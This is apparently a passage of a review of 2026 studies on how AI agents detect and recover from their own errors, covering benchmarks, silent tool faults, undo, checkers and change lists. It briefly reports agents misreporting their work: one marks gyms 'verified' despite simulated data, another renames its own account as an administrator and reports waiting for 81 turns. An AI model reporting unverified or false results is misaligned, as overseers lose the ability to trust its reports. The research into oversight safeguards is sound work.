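| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | desktop and browser | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | desktop and browser | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | desktop and browser | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | websites | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer errors per run than its predecessor and repaired a larger share of them. GPT-5's figure is not directly comparable because the model worked on different tasks in a different harness. Its run records also lack screenshots, so the annotators had less evidence of recovery.

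Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the websites, though a few took much longer, up to 78 steps. Agents that recognised an error typically did so about one step after making it. People catch slips in a similar way, since the next screenshot shows the wrong text in the wrong field.

Recovery here means that the error no longer obstructed the task. The agent could recover by going back or by finding another route, so it may have left unwanted changes behind. Agents completed the task in only 60.0 per cent of the runs in which they recovered from every error the annotators had found. The rate was 18.0 per cent when they recovered from only some errors, slightly below the 20.6 per cent for runs with no recoveries.

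Duan and colleagues also found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5 per cent of other types. They suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another explanation is that some types of error are easier to repair, so an agent that has recovered from an easy type once will probably do so again, whether or not it learned anything.

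### Faults with and without an error message

A wrong field on a screen is easy to see. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how AI agents handle a problem when the only sign of it is a wrong value in a tool's reply. The 24 tasks took place in simulated services, including a file system, a trading platform and a travel agency. In most trials, software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault, and later calls worked normally.

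Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth let the call succeed but altered the reply, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 per cent or dropping an item from a list. A language model then read the tool call, the reply and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem. The judging model was not told whether there had been a fault.

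| What the tool returned | Share of trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| a timeout error | 91.6% |
| an error saying the tool was unavailable | 91.2% |
| an error about a renamed parameter | 91.2% |
| a plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| a correct result | 26.8% |

The average across the three kinds of explicit error was 91.3 per cent. The experiment had 1,920 trials with six models, which were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool.

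The agents missed about two-fifths of the wrong values and also raised many false alarms. If one reply in 100 were wrong and these rates held, then out of 10,000 replies the agent would flag about 59 of the 100 wrong ones and about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct ones. Only about one flag in 46 would mark a real error, so a person who received every flag would soon stop paying attention. The rates come from one set of simulated tasks, but the calculation shows why a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

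Telling the agent to check its results did not help. Kraishan added a line to the prompt of the two Claude versions telling them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 60.6 per cent of wrong values without this line and 59.6 per cent with it. Other prompts or models might respond differently. In an earlier experiment that Kraishan cites, a short warning did help models that only had to judge a single output and were not also carrying out a longer task.

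Extended reasoning did not help either. The reasoning versions of the models were 9.3 percentage points less likely than the ordinary versions to treat a fault as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. Both versions recovered about equally often. A change in an agent's next action is therefore not good evidence that it has understood what went wrong.

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated service with its state after a run without faults. When the fault was a wrong value, the two matched in 60.4 per cent of trials, close to the 63.3 per cent for two fault-free runs. But this comparison can miss errors in values the agent only read, and many of the wrong values were of this kind. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and reports it to the user, the account itself doesn't change, so the trial counts as a success.

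Agents may also have noticed some faults without writing about them. The judging model agreed with Kraishan's own assessment in 85.9 per cent of the trials used to check it.

In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tried to improve recovery by changing how an error reaches the model. When their software detects a failed call, it can repeat the error in a new message with a sentence of guidance, such as advice to try the same call again. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. On Kraishan's 24 tasks, it made no measurable difference. The software recognises failures by error flags and wording, so it can't respond to a wrong value that has neither.

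The wrong price in the release example is harder to detect than Kraishan's altered replies. The database stores what the agent sent, so if the agent reads the price back, it gets 45 and the check appears to succeed.

### Evidence that agents ignore

Sometimes the agent does have the information it needs to notice a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from two public collections, in which several agents worked together on questions and programming tasks. In 68 of the runs (72 per cent), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed.

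| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| an agent received it but never mentioned it | 41 |
| an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| an agent acted on it | 7 |
| no agent received it | 1 |

In one case, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Agents responded to a problem or suspicion in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the wrong belief or data. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in another form.

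This also limits what checkpoints can do. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the shared data contained wrong information, which restoring one agent would not correct. Agents that rewound without keeping a lesson did badly in Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, and agents that kept a wrong lesson would presumably do no better.

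Wang and colleagues illustrate how such errors develop with a run outside the 95, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. While logged into the company's chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Two observations contained evidence of what had gone wrong, but the agent did not act on them. Restoring the agent's context would not have changed the account's name back.

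In the larger of the two collections, the error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the symptom appeared much later. Rolling back once the symptom appears may also erase a good deal of the work done since the error.

Claude read each run in full and annotated it, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how well people agree with the annotations. They did compare the annotations for 88 runs with existing human labels for the step that decided the failure. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59 per cent of cases. The two labels mark slightly different things, since an error may begin before the step that makes failure certain.

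### Whether agents try to go back

An agent may leave a mistake in place because it didn't notice it or because it doesn't know how to reverse it. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by comparing agents that simply continued with agents told to restore a particular earlier state.

The researchers began with runs in which an agent had completed a task, and kept only those that succeeded again in three replays. They returned to a point in the middle of each run and had the same model deliberately take a wrong action. The agent then had a limited number of steps to recover, after which the researchers carried out the rest of the original actions. The agent passed if these actions still completed the task and the screen closely matched the target. Carrying out the remaining actions can reveal a difference in a hidden setting even when two screens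 look identical.

The table gives the success rates for agents that received no instruction to recover, on a set of Linux desktop tasks.

| Model | At most 2 recovery steps | At most 10 recovery steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The three general-purpose models did worse with ten steps than with two, probably because they carried on with the task. If an agent corrects its mistake and then makes progress, the system no longer matches the earlier state, so the agent fails the test even though a user would be satisfied. The low figures therefore do not mean that agents overlooked nearly all the errors.

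When Bang and colleagues told the agents to go back and showed them the target screen, success rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across Linux and Windows tasks. The general-purpose models gained most, and could evidently restore some states that they did not restore unprompted. But in this version someone else had already noticed the error and chosen where to return, as a user does with an ordinary undo command.

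The team then replaced that person with another language model, which looked for errors after every step and chose a state to restore. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on whole tasks rose from 70.3 to 71.8 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 38.8 to 41.6. The two models trained specifically to operate computers did worse, with EvoCUA-32B falling from 54.9 to 51.6 per cent. Each figure is the average of only two runs, and the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

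A failed undo can also go unnoticed. In one example, a terminal window still covered the font menu after the agent tried to go back. The agent continued as if the menu were open and scrolled to look for Times New Roman. A harness should therefore confirm that an undo worked before telling the agent that the earlier state is back.

### Why the studies disagree

Agents recovered from about half their errors in ReInBench, while no response fully removed the error in the runs Wang and colleagues examined. The studies selected different runs and defined success differently.

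| Study | Errors examined | Runs included | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | the agents' own errors in applications | completed and failed | the error no longer obstructed the task |
| Kraishan | one fault added to a tool's reply | those in which the planned fault occurred | the agent treated the reply as a problem |
| Wang and colleagues | the agents' own errors | failed only | a response removed the wrong belief or data |
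| Bang and colleagues | one deliberate wrong action | those the agent had previously completed | the agent returned to the earlier state |

Studying only failed runs makes agents look worse at correcting their mistakes than they are. If 100 runs each contain one serious error, and the agents repair 80 of them and succeed, the 20 failed runs will contain no successful repairs, although the true repair rate is 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues' results therefore describe how runs fail but don't measure how often agents correct themselves.

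Agents may do worse in other work than on ReInBench, because many of the benchmark's errors are visible in the next screenshot. Two language models also separately annotated the errors in each run, and three researchers checked their work, but the researchers could see the models' labels. If the annotating models overlook the same hard-to-see errors as the agents, those errors are missing from the count.

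The agents in all four studies used models older than the strongest ones available in October 2026. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8 per cent, so newer models may well do better. A stronger model is also more likely to use evidence already in its context. But if neither the context nor any tool contains the right price, the model has nothing to compare 45 with.

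### Tests, checkers and lists of changes

Wang and colleagues had the annotating model judge which safeguards would have detected the error in each of their failed runs and been able to act on it. A run could have more than one such safeguard.

| Safeguard | Runs it would have reached, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| a separate checker that reads the evidence | 70 |
| the terms of the task, fixed at the start | 64 |
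| checking beliefs against the real state before acting | 41 |
| human review | 31 |
| tests | 20 |
| a checkpoint | 1 |

The figure for checkpoints seems odd, given that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 runs. This is probably because a checkpoint can restore a state but can't detect a problem with it. These figures are judgements about recorded runs, since nobody repeated the runs with the safeguards in place.

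A test compares the result of the work with a rule. For the release, a program could compare every price in the shop with the approved price list after each change. Because the test checks the prices directly, it works whether the agent changed them with the set_price tool or a shell command. Its output can also show the agent exactly what is wrong. Woo and colleagues describe another group's experiment in which software added a note to a tool's result, naming the rule the result broke and the tools available for recovery. Success on ToolMaze rose from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent across four models.

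However, somebody has to write the rule beforehand, and a weak rule will let errors through. A mistaken price change from 40 to 45 would pass a test that every price is a positive number. It would also pass a test that no price changes by more than 20 per cent, because the increase is 12.5 per cent.

A separate checker, such as another language model, can look for problems that nobody wrote a test for. The evidence it reads matters more than the number of checks. If two checkers each miss 40 per cent of errors independently, together they miss 16 per cent. But if both rely on a task description that wrongly gives the price as 45, both will accept it, and adding a third that reads it won't help. In 44 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, a check approved something wrong. The underlying errors included invented facts, bad decisions and garbled task descriptions, so catching them would have required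 different evidence in different runs.

A checker also needs a low rate of false alarms if its warnings go to a person. Duan and colleagues tried to reduce unnecessary interventions by predicting whether an agent would repair an error itself. Their method, ReCoF, identified between 59 and 75 per cent of the errors that agents left unrepaired, depending on the model. It can help a harness decide whether to wait or call for help, but only after something else has detected the error.

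The harness can also give the person a readable list of changes. A full log of tool calls is a poor substitute, because it mixes the few lasting changes with everything the agent read or tried. For the release, the list could be as short as this:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product price in the live shop | 40 | 45 |
| Servers in the shared settings file | 2 | 4 |
| Folder of old drafts | 312 files | deleted |
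| Email to customers | not sent | waiting, gives the price as 45 |

The harness should build the list of changes by comparing the actual states before and after the work, not from the agent's account. It should send the list to someone who knows the right price, soon enough for them to act before any retention window closes. If every task produced a long list, people would tend to stop reading it, as they do with frequent confirmation dialogs.

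Showing people the state does not guarantee that they will correct it. For example, people supervising an agent made successful corrections no more often with Yang and colleagues' TaskVM than with a chat window.

### Interfaces that agents can read

Agents can also miss errors because an interface shows its state in a way that suits only people. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reconsider ten rules for interface design by the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen. They argue that five apply to agents unchanged, including consistency, error prevention and help with recovering from errors, and that the other five need adapting, including the rules that a system should keep its status visible and give users control.

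Visible status needs adapting because an agent usually sees separate screenshots. A "Saved" message shown for one second may vanish between two of them. A person watching the screen would see it, but the agent may conclude that the save failed and save again. Control needs adapting because an agent may not find a hidden shortcut or gesture. Shaking a phone to undo typing is an extreme example.

Liu and colleagues propose four additions to Nielsen's rules:

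- Keep important states visible and explicit on the screen.
- Keep the layout and the controls consistent.
- Provide a clear control for going forward, going back or recovering at each step.
- Offer instructions that an agent can easily find and follow.

They tested these rules with pairs of word processors that had the same functions but different interfaces. With all four additions, success rates rose from 13 to 59 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small general-purpose model; from 12 to 54 per cent for OpenCUA-7B, a model trained to operate computers; and from 21 to 61 per cent for a system that combined GPT-5.4 Mini with another small model. Clear controls for moving between steps, tested separately, raised each system's success rate by 20 percentage points.

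These gains are large, but the researchers designed the tasks to depend on the parts of the interface they had changed, so the average gain in ordinary software is probably smaller. Larger models may also have less trouble with the original interfaces. The experiment measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they noticed their own mistakes. People who compared screenshots of the two versions mostly rated them equal, but they did not have to work with either version.

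The most useful change for undo would be to keep the result of an action on the screen. A shop's price page could permanently display "45, changed from 40 by the release agent at 14:05", with a button to restore the old price. Both a person and an agent could then see what had changed and how to reverse it, but they couldn't tell from the page that 45 is wrong unless it also displayed the approved price.

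### Catching the wrong price

Which safeguard catches the price depends on where the error began.

| Where the error began | Test against the approved price list | Checker that reads only the agent's context | List of changes sent to the pricing manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a list that says 40 | catches it | may catch it, since the list is in the context | catches it if the manager reads carefully |
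| The request to the agent said 45 | catches it | finds no contradiction | catches it if the manager reads carefully |
| The approved list itself says 45 by mistake | passes the wrong price | finds no contradiction | catches it only if the manager knows the right price from elsewhere |

A clearer interface could help with the misreading, for instance by making two rows of the list harder to confuse. It would not help if the request or the list was wrong.

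The test is the best choice for the first two cases because it takes few resources and runs every time, whether or not anyone is paying attention. In the third case, the agent has carried out the instruction correctly, and the error comes from a person's mistaken plan or an earlier slip. To find the error, someone needs another source of information, such as the supplier's contract or a memory of the meeting where the team agreed the price.

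The harness also has to run the checks at the right moment. If the test compares the prices after the database change but before the email goes out, the team only has to reset one number and refund any orders from those few minutes. If it runs overnight, customers will already have received the wrong price by email.
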